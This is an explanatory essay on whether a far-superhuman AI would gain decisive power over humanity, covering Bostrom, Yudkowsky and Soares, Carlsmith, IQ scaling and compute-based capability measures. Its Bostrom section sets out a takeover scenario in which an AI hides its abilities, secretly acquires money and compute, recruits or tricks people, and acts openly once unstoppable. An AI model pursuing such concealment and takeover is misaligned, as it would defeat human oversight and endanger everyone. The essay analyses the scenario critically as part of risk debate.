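# Intelligence and power: whether a mind of IQ 3,000 would have a decisive advantage over humans

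## The argument from intelligence to power

The argument from intelligence to power holds that a mind much smarter than any human would gather more resources than humans have and eventually control what happens to them. The everyday version compares people with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on people, and the usual explanation is that people are smarter. A mind with an IQ of 3,000, the argument goes, would be to people roughly what people are to gorillas, so it would control human fate too. IQ places a person within a human population, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 3,000 is far beyond what any test could measure, so here it just means "enormously smarter".

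Bostrom gave the best-known version of the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humanity would depend on the machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a close relative of it the second species argument. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rely on this step from intelligence to power. They also need other steps, especially about what a machine would aim at, since a machine with power over humanity might choose to protect it. The step from intelligence to power concerns only who would prevail if human and machine aims conflicted.

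### Intelligence, resources and power

"Intelligence" has two senses in this debate. Test intelligence is skill at abstract reasoning and related mental tasks, compared with other people, as measured by IQ tests. Goal-achieving ability is the capacity to achieve one's aims across many situations, and writers on AI often mean this by "intelligence".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, use the second sense in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. Good predictors converge because there is only one reality to predict, but two equally good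 steerers may pursue opposite outcomes, like generals on opposite sides of a war. On this definition, a stock market is intelligent about short-term share prices and a chess program about chess. The definition also includes charm and cunning. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the observation that nerds do not run the world by explaining that they mean the property that separates humans from mice, and that charisma is as much a product of the brain as engineering skill is.

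A definition this broad risks making intelligence mean the same thing as power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and being asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book in the magazine Reason, similarly argues that including the ability to steer the world in the meaning of "intelligence" assumes the conclusion. Google Maps can predict a commute without being able to drive the car, so the ability to predict does not imply the ability to steer.

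The complaint is fair, but it can be met by defining goal-achieving ability as what an agent can achieve from a given starting point. Much of what Stalin achieved reflects the state he commanded, though how he came to command it still needs explaining. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use this reading in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, where they explain "smarter at chess" as the ability to win with fewer resources. For example, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would probably beat an ordinary player even after giving up a rook. Ability and starting position are then separate quantities, and whether one can make up for the other is a question of fact.

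Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "more intelligent" in a narrower sense, to mean only better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering and the like. The definition expressly excludes being better at achieving objectives, so whether intelligence leads to success remains open to argument.

The remaining terms are easier.

- **Resources** are whatever an agent can use for its ends: money, matter, energy and computing power, but also allies, legal rights and trust.
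- **Power** is the ability to get an outcome even when others oppose it. It is therefore relative. Bostrom observes that an agent's ability to shape the future depends on its capabilities compared with those of rivals whose goals conflict with its own, as well as on their absolute size. Carlsmith uses "power" more loosely, for anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, which is close to what "resources" means here.
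- **Superintelligence** is Bostrom's term for a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
- A **decisive strategic advantage**, also Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow "complete world domination".

A decisive strategic advantage is by far the hardest of these to achieve. An agent could be the richest on Earth, or do terrible damage in a war it lost, without having one.

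### From Yudkowsky's essay to the 2025 book

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay hosted by MIRI. He imagines an observer of life on Earth five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species seemed about to win. The ancestors of humans had soft fingers too weak to break a tree. The observer would have found it absurd that their descendants would smelt steel, edit DNA and leave footprints on the Moon, because there was no visible path from fingers to DNA. To people who object that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money, Yudkowsky replies that humans started with neither guns nor money and used their intelligence to create both.

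His reply works against anyone who treats guns and money as independent of intelligence, but it does less to show that a single new mind would gain power. Humanity as a whole invented guns and money, over a very long time and with no smarter species to stop it. A machine would arrive in a world where other agents already own the guns and money and have written the laws about both. The essay does not explain how the machine would overcome those agents.

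Bostrom's book partly fills that gap. He lists six strategically important tasks instead of using IQ, since nobody could tell from a superhuman score what the machine could do. A system that sufficiently excels at one of these tasks has the corresponding "cognitive superpower".

| Superpower | Skills | What an AI could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Higher intelligence, and through it the other five superpowers |
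| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting toward distant goals | Success against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, infrastructure, military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology and the path to it | Military force, surveillance, space colonization |
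| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Wealth with which to buy influence, services and hardware |

The list names ways to turn thinking into resources, which make up most of the right-hand column. Bostrom combines them in a takeover scenario. An AI first improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities while it earns or steals money and computing power and recruits people to do physical tasks for it. It moves openly only once it is too strong to stop. In one illustration Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, an AI designs proteins that assemble into tiny machines, orders the DNA for them by email, and pays or tricks someone to get the vials mixed. Bostrom warns readers against dwelling on such details, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any a human can think of.

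However, Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to this chapter. Anyone who grants that a machine has the strategizing superpower therefore grants that it plans better than everyone else put together. A machine could be far cleverer than any single person and still lack this superpower.

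Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in stronger terms. Their 2025 chapter on a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence is titled "We'd Lose", whereas Bostrom had written that the project controlling the first superintelligence would "probably" have a decisive strategic advantage. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physics permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves. They add that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as a group that turned a relatively small lead in technology and planning into dominance.

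### The six premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is a quantity that can far exceed any human's.
2. Machines can reach such levels.
3. A more intelligent agent is better at reaching its goals, also against opposition.
4. More resources serve almost any goal, so the agent will gather them.
5. This advantage outweighs what humans start with, such as numbers, property, law and weapons.
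6. The result is lasting control.

The first two premises establish that such a mind could exist. They don't cover how fast it would arrive or whether it would come through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Premise 3 is that intelligence helps, and premise 4 is that the mind would use its intelligence to seek money, computing power, allies and other means to its goals. Premise 4 rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means.

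Accepting all four premises means accepting that smarter agents tend to do better and that a very smart machine would probably do very well. This conclusion is substantial, but it is compatible with a world in which the machine is one rich and influential participant among many, under laws it did not write. The argument so far does not compare the size of the machine's advantage with the obstacles it would face.

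Premise 5 makes that comparison, and it does not follow from premise 3. Two invented formulas show why. Let human ability equal 1, and suppose first that an agent's strength in a contest is its resources multiplied by its ability. A machine with an ability of 1,000 then wins with anything over a thousandth of humanity's resources. Now suppose instead that strength is resources multiplied by *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is ability. More ability still always helps, so premise 3 holds. But the multiplier is one half for humans and below 1 for any mind, so a machine with less than half of humanity's resources loses no matter how intelligent it is. The formulas differ in the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves for each added unit of cognitive ability when everything else stays the same. Premise 5 requires those returns to stay high far above the human level.

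Even under the second formula, a machine with time to gather resources quietly could cross the halfway mark before anyone challenged it. The secret phase matters so much in Bostrom's scenario because it lets a small starting position grow. Premise 4 therefore bears on how much power the machine could gain, as well as on its motives. How much the argument relies on premise 5 depends on how early humans notice and respond.

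The opponent also changes between the premises, since premise 3 compares one agent with another and premise 5 sets the machine against humanity as a whole. Carlsmith points out that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, rather than unaided individuals. Beating the cleverest person alive is much easier than beating the organizations such people work for. A machine could form groups of its own, though, with copies of itself or with human allies.

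Premise 6 adds that the machine keeps its lead. Many people have won wars and elections and later lost what they won. A decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense must be large enough for world domination, so it depends on premise 5, which puts the machine ahead of everyone together. Lasting control also depends on premise 6, because the leader must use its advantage to stop rivals from catching up. Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. People can be confident of the first four premises and still disagree widely about premises 5 and 6.

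### Defenders and doubters

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the whole chain most confidently, and Bostrom defends it with more hedges. Carlsmith finds the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". He defends a related argument that many AI systems together, rather than one dominant system, could disempower humanity. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs of merely human ability could win by rivalling civilization in population and resources, so his version does not need premise 1. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer of the 2025 book for the magazine The Argument accepts that a true superintelligence could defeat humanity, and compares human plans to contain it with five-year-olds' plans to raid the cookies. The reviewer doubts, however, that current projects will build one.

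Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects premise 1's assumption that intelligence is a single scale. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Morning Coffee, objects to self-improvement as a route to premise 2 because no known intelligent entity has designed anything smarter than itself. Against premise 4, the psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligent agents must become conquerors, and the essayist Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar case using the example of an unambitious roommate. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book, disputes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and asks whether the machine might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. Patel argues that power comes from the authority and trust that make other people cooperate, and expects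 automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

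## What an IQ of 3,000 would mean

The first premise of the argument treats intelligence as a quantity that can far exceed any human's. But the IQ scale that psychologists use works more like finishing positions in a race, which show who came first but not by how much. An IQ of 3,000 is therefore not an amount of intelligence in the way that 3,000 kilograms is an amount of mass.

### How psychologists build the scale

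The makers of an IQ test give it to a sample of people who represent some population, usually one age group in one country. For each raw score, usually the number of correct answers, they work out what share of the sample scored lower. Then they find the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same share of the area to its left. If that point is *z* standard deviations above the mean, the IQ is 100 + 15*z*. Someone who does better than 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115. Someone who does better than 97.7% is two standard deviations above and gets 130.

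The bell shape therefore comes from the conversion, whatever the raw scores looked like. A 15-point step is a step in rank, so going from 100 to 115 may not take as much extra ability as going from 130 to 145. The scale also has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, and an IQ of 3,000 would not mean thirty times the average intelligence.

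An IQ of 3,000 has no meaning on the standard scale, because no human population could be large enough to contain someone ranked that high. The score is *z* = (3,000 − 100)/15, or about 193, standard deviations above the mean. The share of a normal curve above a large value of *z* is roughly e^(−*z*²/2) / (*z*√(2π)), which for this score is about 1 in 10^8,119. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The top scorer among the eight billion people now alive would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ near 195.

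In practice, IQ tests stop being reliable well below 195. About one person in 740 scores above 145, so a sample of a few thousand people includes only a few of them, and test makers have little good data beyond that point. If a machine answered every question correctly, they could report only that it outscored everyone in the sample, and they would have to report the same about a machine a thousand times more capable.

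Bostrom gives his own reason for setting IQ aside by imagining an AI with an IQ of 6,455. It might consist of special-purpose algorithms that solve standard test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". His objection would hold even if someone fixed the arithmetic behind such scores, because it concerns whether they predict ability at anything besides the test.

### Tying IQ to computation

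There is a way of building tests that does not depend on rank. Item response theory places people and questions on the same scale, so that a question's difficulty and a person's ability are both points on it. The chance of solving a question then rises along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *d*)))

Here *x* is the person's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty and *k* sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving the question is 50%. For a typical IQ question, the chance climbs from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though the climb takes only 25 points for some questions and 70 or more for others. If a question has a difficulty of 100 and a 50-point climb, people with an IQ of 75 solve it 10% of the time, people with an IQ of 125 solve it 90% of the time, and people with an IQ of 150 solve it almost 99% of the time.

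On this approach, a score above 195 could represent the difficulty of the problems a mind solves half the time, including problems no person can solve.

A 2026 proposal uses this idea to extend the IQ scale to machines. It measures AI growth in effective compute, the computation used to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms and data. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes a definition by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. They count an algorithmic improvement as the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without it. Results on AI benchmarks also follow S-curves, and answers on a typical benchmark go from mostly wrong to mostly right as effective compute rises about tenfold. Answers to an IQ question make the same shift over about 50 IQ points, so the proposal counts each tenfold increase in effective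 compute as 50 IQ points. It presents this rate as a guess and gives a range of 25 to 100 points.

If IQ rises with the logarithm of effective compute, at 50 points per factor of ten, then going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900/50 = 18 orders of magnitude more compute. Better chips might supply about 5 before conventional computing reaches the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Better algorithms might supply about 5 more. The remaining 8 would have to come from more hardware and power, and data centers already use around 1% of the world's electricity. Going from 100 to 3,000 takes 2,900/50 = 58 orders of magnitude.

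The proposal also estimates the highest IQ that anyone could build in the solar system. A swarm of computers that captured all of the Sun's energy output might deliver about 25 orders of magnitude more computation than today's AI chips, which corresponds to about 1,250 IQ points. Generous allowances for better algorithms and quantum computing bring the maximum to about 2,000. By this estimate, a mind of IQ 3,000 would be physically impossible within the solar system.

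That conclusion depends heavily on the guessed exchange rate. At 50 points per order of magnitude, a ceiling of 2,000 is 38 orders of magnitude above IQ 100. The table keeps those 38 orders fixed and changes only the rate.

| IQ points per tenfold rise in effective compute | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 1,000 | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 3,000 | Ceiling for the solar system |
|---|---|---|---|
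| 25 | 36 | 116 | about 1,050 |
| 50 | 18 | 58 | about 2,000 |
| 100 | 9 | 29 | about 3,900 |

At 100 points per step, a mind of IQ 3,000 is well below the physical limit. It would still be just below the limit if physics allowed only 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, 25 from hardware and 5 from algorithms. A factor of two in the exchange rate, which is well within the proposal's range, therefore determines whether such a mind is possible.

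The lower rates do little to weaken the argument from intelligence to power, because it hardly depends on the number 3,000. The same proposal holds that a gap of about 100 points would be enough to win a conflict reliably, though that claim needs separate support. The scale is logarithmic, so the difference between two scores is meaningful but their ratio is not, as with the Elo ratings of chess players.

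### Weak points of the logarithmic scale

Much of a benchmark curve's shape comes from how the test is designed. Designers don't publish benchmarks that current models already pass, and they mix easy and hard questions so that a new benchmark lasts a while. The curve also has to flatten as scores approach 100%. Benchmarks might well show similar S-curves however fast AI improves, in which case the tenfold figure partly measures how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Single questions would make a better test than whole benchmarks. Researchers could give unpublished IQ questions to people and to a series of models trained with different amounts of compute, then compare the widths of the curves. Nobody appears to have done this properly.

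The logarithm is also partly a choice. In the formula above, every 50-point step multiplies the odds of solving a question by 81, since odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 1. A mind with an IQ of 3,000 is 58 steps above the average person, so its odds are about 10^111 times as high. Measuring ability by these odds instead of by points would fit every observation just as well, but the same mind would then be 10^111 times as able as an average person instead of 2,900 points above one. The logarithmic scale is tidier because curves for easy and hard questions have similar widths on it, but this does not show that equal steps bring equal gains in anything people care about.

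Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses another scale, accuracy, which it defines as the reciprocal of a language model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so ten times the compute raises accuracy by about 12%, and doubling accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Fifty-eight orders of magnitude more compute would multiply accuracy by roughly 800 if the trend continued that far, but it can't, because some of any text is unpredictable. Whether intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute therefore depends on how intelligence is defined, and measuring compute alone can't settle how useful the extra intelligence would be.

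The proposal also extrapolates a long way. The rank-based scale and the item-response scale agree closely between about IQ 70 and IQ 145, a range of 75 points, which is 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the proposal's rate. Reaching 3,000 would take 58 orders of magnitude. The conversion is awkward even within the human range. It implies that people at IQ 145 have about 60 times the effective compute of people at IQ 55, yet human brains do not differ nearly that much in size or energy use. The difference would have to lie in how efficiently brains learn, or in how much of the brain takes part in abstract thought.

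A last difficulty is that effective compute can increase more than intelligence. Redwood Research points out that better algorithms can bring more copies of a system or higher speed, as well as better thinking. A million copies of a mind with an IQ of 140 would each score 140 on an IQ test, but together they could do things that one copy could not. A limit on the IQ of a single mind therefore wouldn't limit what a large group of machines could do.

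### AI scores on human IQ tests

People already give AI systems IQ tests and convert the results to IQ scores using human norms. The best-known project, TrackingAI, uses a public online test from Mensa Norway, whose questions and answers may be in a model's training data, and an offline test meant to rule that out. On the offline test, the leading score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus later scored 130 and the smaller Claude 5 Sonnet 113. Scores on the public test are higher. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports a tie at 145 in April 2026 between versions of xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, up from a top score of 135 the year before. Familiar questions may explain part of the gap, although the two tests also differ in content.

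The offline scores are the only rough check on the 50-point guess. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, while the scores rose by only 15 to 20 points a year. Taken at face value, that is 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude, which is below the proposal's range, and IQ 3,000 would need 145 to 193 orders of magnitude more compute. The proposal treats this rate as a lower bound because an AI finds some questions far easier than a person would and others far harder, so its total score climbs more slowly than its skill on any one kind of question. This is a reasonable defence, but it also implies that a single total describes such a system badly.

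How uneven AI skills are depends on the date and the model. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which language models did very well on verbal questions but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles. By September 2026, that finding no longer fitted the best systems. ARC Prize, which tests AI on abstract visual puzzles, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 at 98.5% on one of its puzzle sets and 95% on another. But xAI's Grok 4.7, from the same month, was still uneven, scoring about 90% on one set and about 10% on another.

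An IQ test also leaves out most of the abilities that the argument from intelligence to power depends on. It takes an hour or so and consists of short puzzles with known answers. It does not test whether someone can persuade an opponent, find a flaw in a computer network, keep a plan going for a year or learn a new trade, and these are close to the skills on Bostrom's list of superpowers. Psychologists can use puzzles to predict other things about people because human abilities tend to rise and fall together. A machine's high score does not show whether its abilities do the same. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes a website that places more than 50 models on the bell curve of human IQ. Some commentators praised it for making a confusing market readable, and others called the framework misleading. Both reactions make sense, because the site gives a quick ranking of models but also encourages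 readers to picture a person with that IQ.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel take this objection further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They reject the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and that sometimes mixes real insight with errors few people would make. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that far exceed people at some tasks and fall far below them at others.

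Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. To measure this with a single number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. Different but equally reasonable choices at these steps would give very different numbers, and no fact determines which choices are right. Human performance isn't a neutral standard either, because people find language easy and abstract logic hard, and they cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that IQ scores correlate with a broader set of abilities in at most one species, humans, so a machine's score would not show that it has those abilities.

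This is a strong argument against any precise figure, including 3,000, but a weaker one against the idea of superintelligence. A machine that did better than every human at every task that matters would rank above humans however the tasks were weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains of interest, comes close to this case. Weighting becomes a problem when a system is ahead in some areas and behind in others, as today's models are, or when someone asks how far ahead a machine is. Premise 1 can therefore be defended without a single scale if it is stated as superiority in every area.

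The objection also applies to people who dismiss AI because of its silly mistakes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that these failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. How much power a system could gain depends greatly on which tasks it fails at. A machine that plans brilliantly might still be dangerous even if it cannot count the letters in a word. But if a machine loses track of a plan after a day, it probably could not carry out the long, secret preparation in Bostrom's takeover scenario, even if it can solve any mathematical problem.

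### Other yardsticks

Researchers who track AI progress mostly use measures built for machines. Of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index is the most similar to IQ. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index applies item response theory to many benchmarks at once. This puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, even though no model has taken every test. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. These scores resemble IQs only by accident, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting the model GPT-5 at 150, not by reference to a human population.

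The index can measure change over time better than a human IQ test can. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But a ten-point gain has no fixed meaning outside the benchmarks. They cover only what people thought worth testing in AI systems, so a model's score would not change if it developed an ability that none of them tests.

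METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, that length was almost five hours. Hours, unlike IQ points, have a zero and a fixed size. They also relate more directly to power, since achieving goals depends partly on carrying out long plans. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, an essay from 2025, objects that METR's short tasks tend to be easy ones such as a web search, whereas the long ones also demand specialised knowledge and harder problem-solving. The method also cannot place a machine that does what no person could finish in a lifetime, because somebody has to complete each task to time it.

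The newest candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, is the model's average prediction error per fragment. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments each time.

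Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that different training methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because text it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. He wants developers to agree on limits, defined partly by perplexity, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI behavior better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that loss on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems.

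Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but describes drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet Anthropic's internal capability index gives them 127 and 142.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the later o3 scores 149, again with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. A less capable model can even have a lower loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Kaplan also warns that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

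In the terms Yudkowsky and Soares use, perplexity measures prediction, whereas much of what reinforcement learning adds is steering. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among downloadable models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). The result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, but it suggests that perplexity alone misses about half of recent progress.

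Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own code and splits text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more fragments per word, which lowers the loss per fragment without improving the model's predictions. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove much of this problem.

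Perplexity is also a poor scale for a mind far above the human level. No predictor, however intelligent, can know which of two equally good names a programmer will pick for a variable, so the loss can never reach zero. On OpenAI's test code, a model at 0.76 is therefore less than 0.76 units from the best possible predictor. Small differences in loss can correspond to very large differences in ability, and nobody knows in advance what those will be. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 and writes that he does not know what they will be. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Yudkowsky, remarking on the chart, said no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Bostrom had made much the same complaint about an IQ of 6,455.

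## Whether intelligence can rise far above the human level

Premise 1 is that intelligence can far exceed any human's, and premise 2 is that machines can reach such levels. Both can be judged without an IQ scale. The physical limits on human brains are relevant to the first, and the record of AI research is relevant to the second.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarizes Bostrom's chapter on three ways a mind could exceed humans. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that chimpanzees cannot.

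The three forms suit different tasks. Someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Extra people help more with a job that splits into parts, such as translating a long book. Bostrom expects that any of the forms could eventually create the other two. For example, a fast enough mind could spend what feels to it like a century designing a better mind.

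One argument that intelligence can rise far above the human level is that machines avoid the brain's physical constraints. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. A data center can hold far more components than a skull. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components run at ten million times the speed of neurons, and signals travel between them at about two million times the speed of signals in the brain. Developers can also copy a trained system exactly, edit it, and in some designs let the copies share memories, whereas each new human expert has to be trained from scratch over decades.

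These comparisons show that physics allows intelligence above the human level, but not how much better a machine would think. A chip that switches ten million times as fast as a neuron does not think ten million times as fast as a person, because large language models need billions of arithmetic operations or more for each word. Even a small fraction of that speedup would matter, though. At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would do the thinking of a 40-year career in about 35 hours.

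Evidence about quality is harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, points out that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. If small differences between brains have such large effects, a mind well outside the human range might achieve far more. But fame accounts for part of this gap. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reports that a model in which scientists cite whoever others already cite explains nearly all of the variation in citations. That is probably too strong, but any productivity measure based on citations will exaggerate differences in ability.

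### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a quality superintelligence is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could understand. He reasons from the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and holds that the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way. A mind either has this ability or lacks it, and humans are the only animals that have it. On his view, no further step like the one from chimpanzees to people is possible. A machine could think faster and remember more, but a person with enough time and suitable tools could understand any idea it had. People could also use the same hardware to extend their own thinking.

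Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is a short story aimed at people who think humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. Mr. Humman, a mediocre small-town chess player who believes he belongs to the "top tier", loses badly to a visiting International Master. He grants that the master plays faster and can handle several games at once, but he can't see how the master's moves could be better than his own, since the master used only rules and ideas that Humman already knew. He takes the same view of intelligence, saying that a species reaches the top once it has language and abstract thought, and that he shares that position with the mathematician John von Neumann.

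A young woman named Tessa replies that Humman's arguments prove too much. If the complexity of intelligence meant that no mind could be smarter than a human, it would also mean that no human could be smarter than a squirrel. She adds that the human brain is limited to the size of a skull and 20 watts of power, which ought to hint at what brains the size of large buildings could do on nuclear power. When Humman appeals to universal computation, Tessa answers that by this standard a vacuum-tube computer from 1945 would be as intelligent as a person. An immortal human could also run a language model with a trillion weights using pen and paper, and still not understand what the model was reasoning about. This would take about two trillion arithmetic operations for each fragment of text, or more than 60,000 years at one operation a second.

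Tessa's replies defeat Humman's argument, but Deutsch can answer them. He claims only that the ability to create explanations, which is separate from computing, is all or nothing. He does not claim that every computer understands things. Nobody has proved or refuted his claim. He can also accept the chess story, because a weak player with unlimited patience could work out why the master's moves were good. Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom defines quality of intelligence by what people cannot do in practice, while Deutsch's claim concerns what they could do in principle.

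Even if Deutsch is right, most of the argument from intelligence to power still stands. A million copies of a person-like mind, each running at 100 times human speed, would do 100 million person-years of thinking in a year. Their opponents would not have 60,000 years to work out what the copies were doing. Premises 3 to 6 could all still hold for such a group of minds.

If Deutsch is right, however, the comparison with gorillas is weaker. A gorilla could never understand a land registry, however long it studied one, but nothing would be similarly beyond human understanding. Humans who discovered a machine's plan early enough could understand it and respond. The outcome would then depend more on secrecy and speed, and people with access to similar hardware would have a better chance of keeping up.

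### Good's intelligence explosion

Machines might reach such levels through an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. In the passage quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

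Good's passage gives a reason to think that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would stay large. If the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 units. The missing assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

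Bostrom expresses the problem as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, its optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. The formula is useful for separating effort from difficulty, but it predicts little by itself, because nobody can measure recalcitrance except by observing how fast the system improves.

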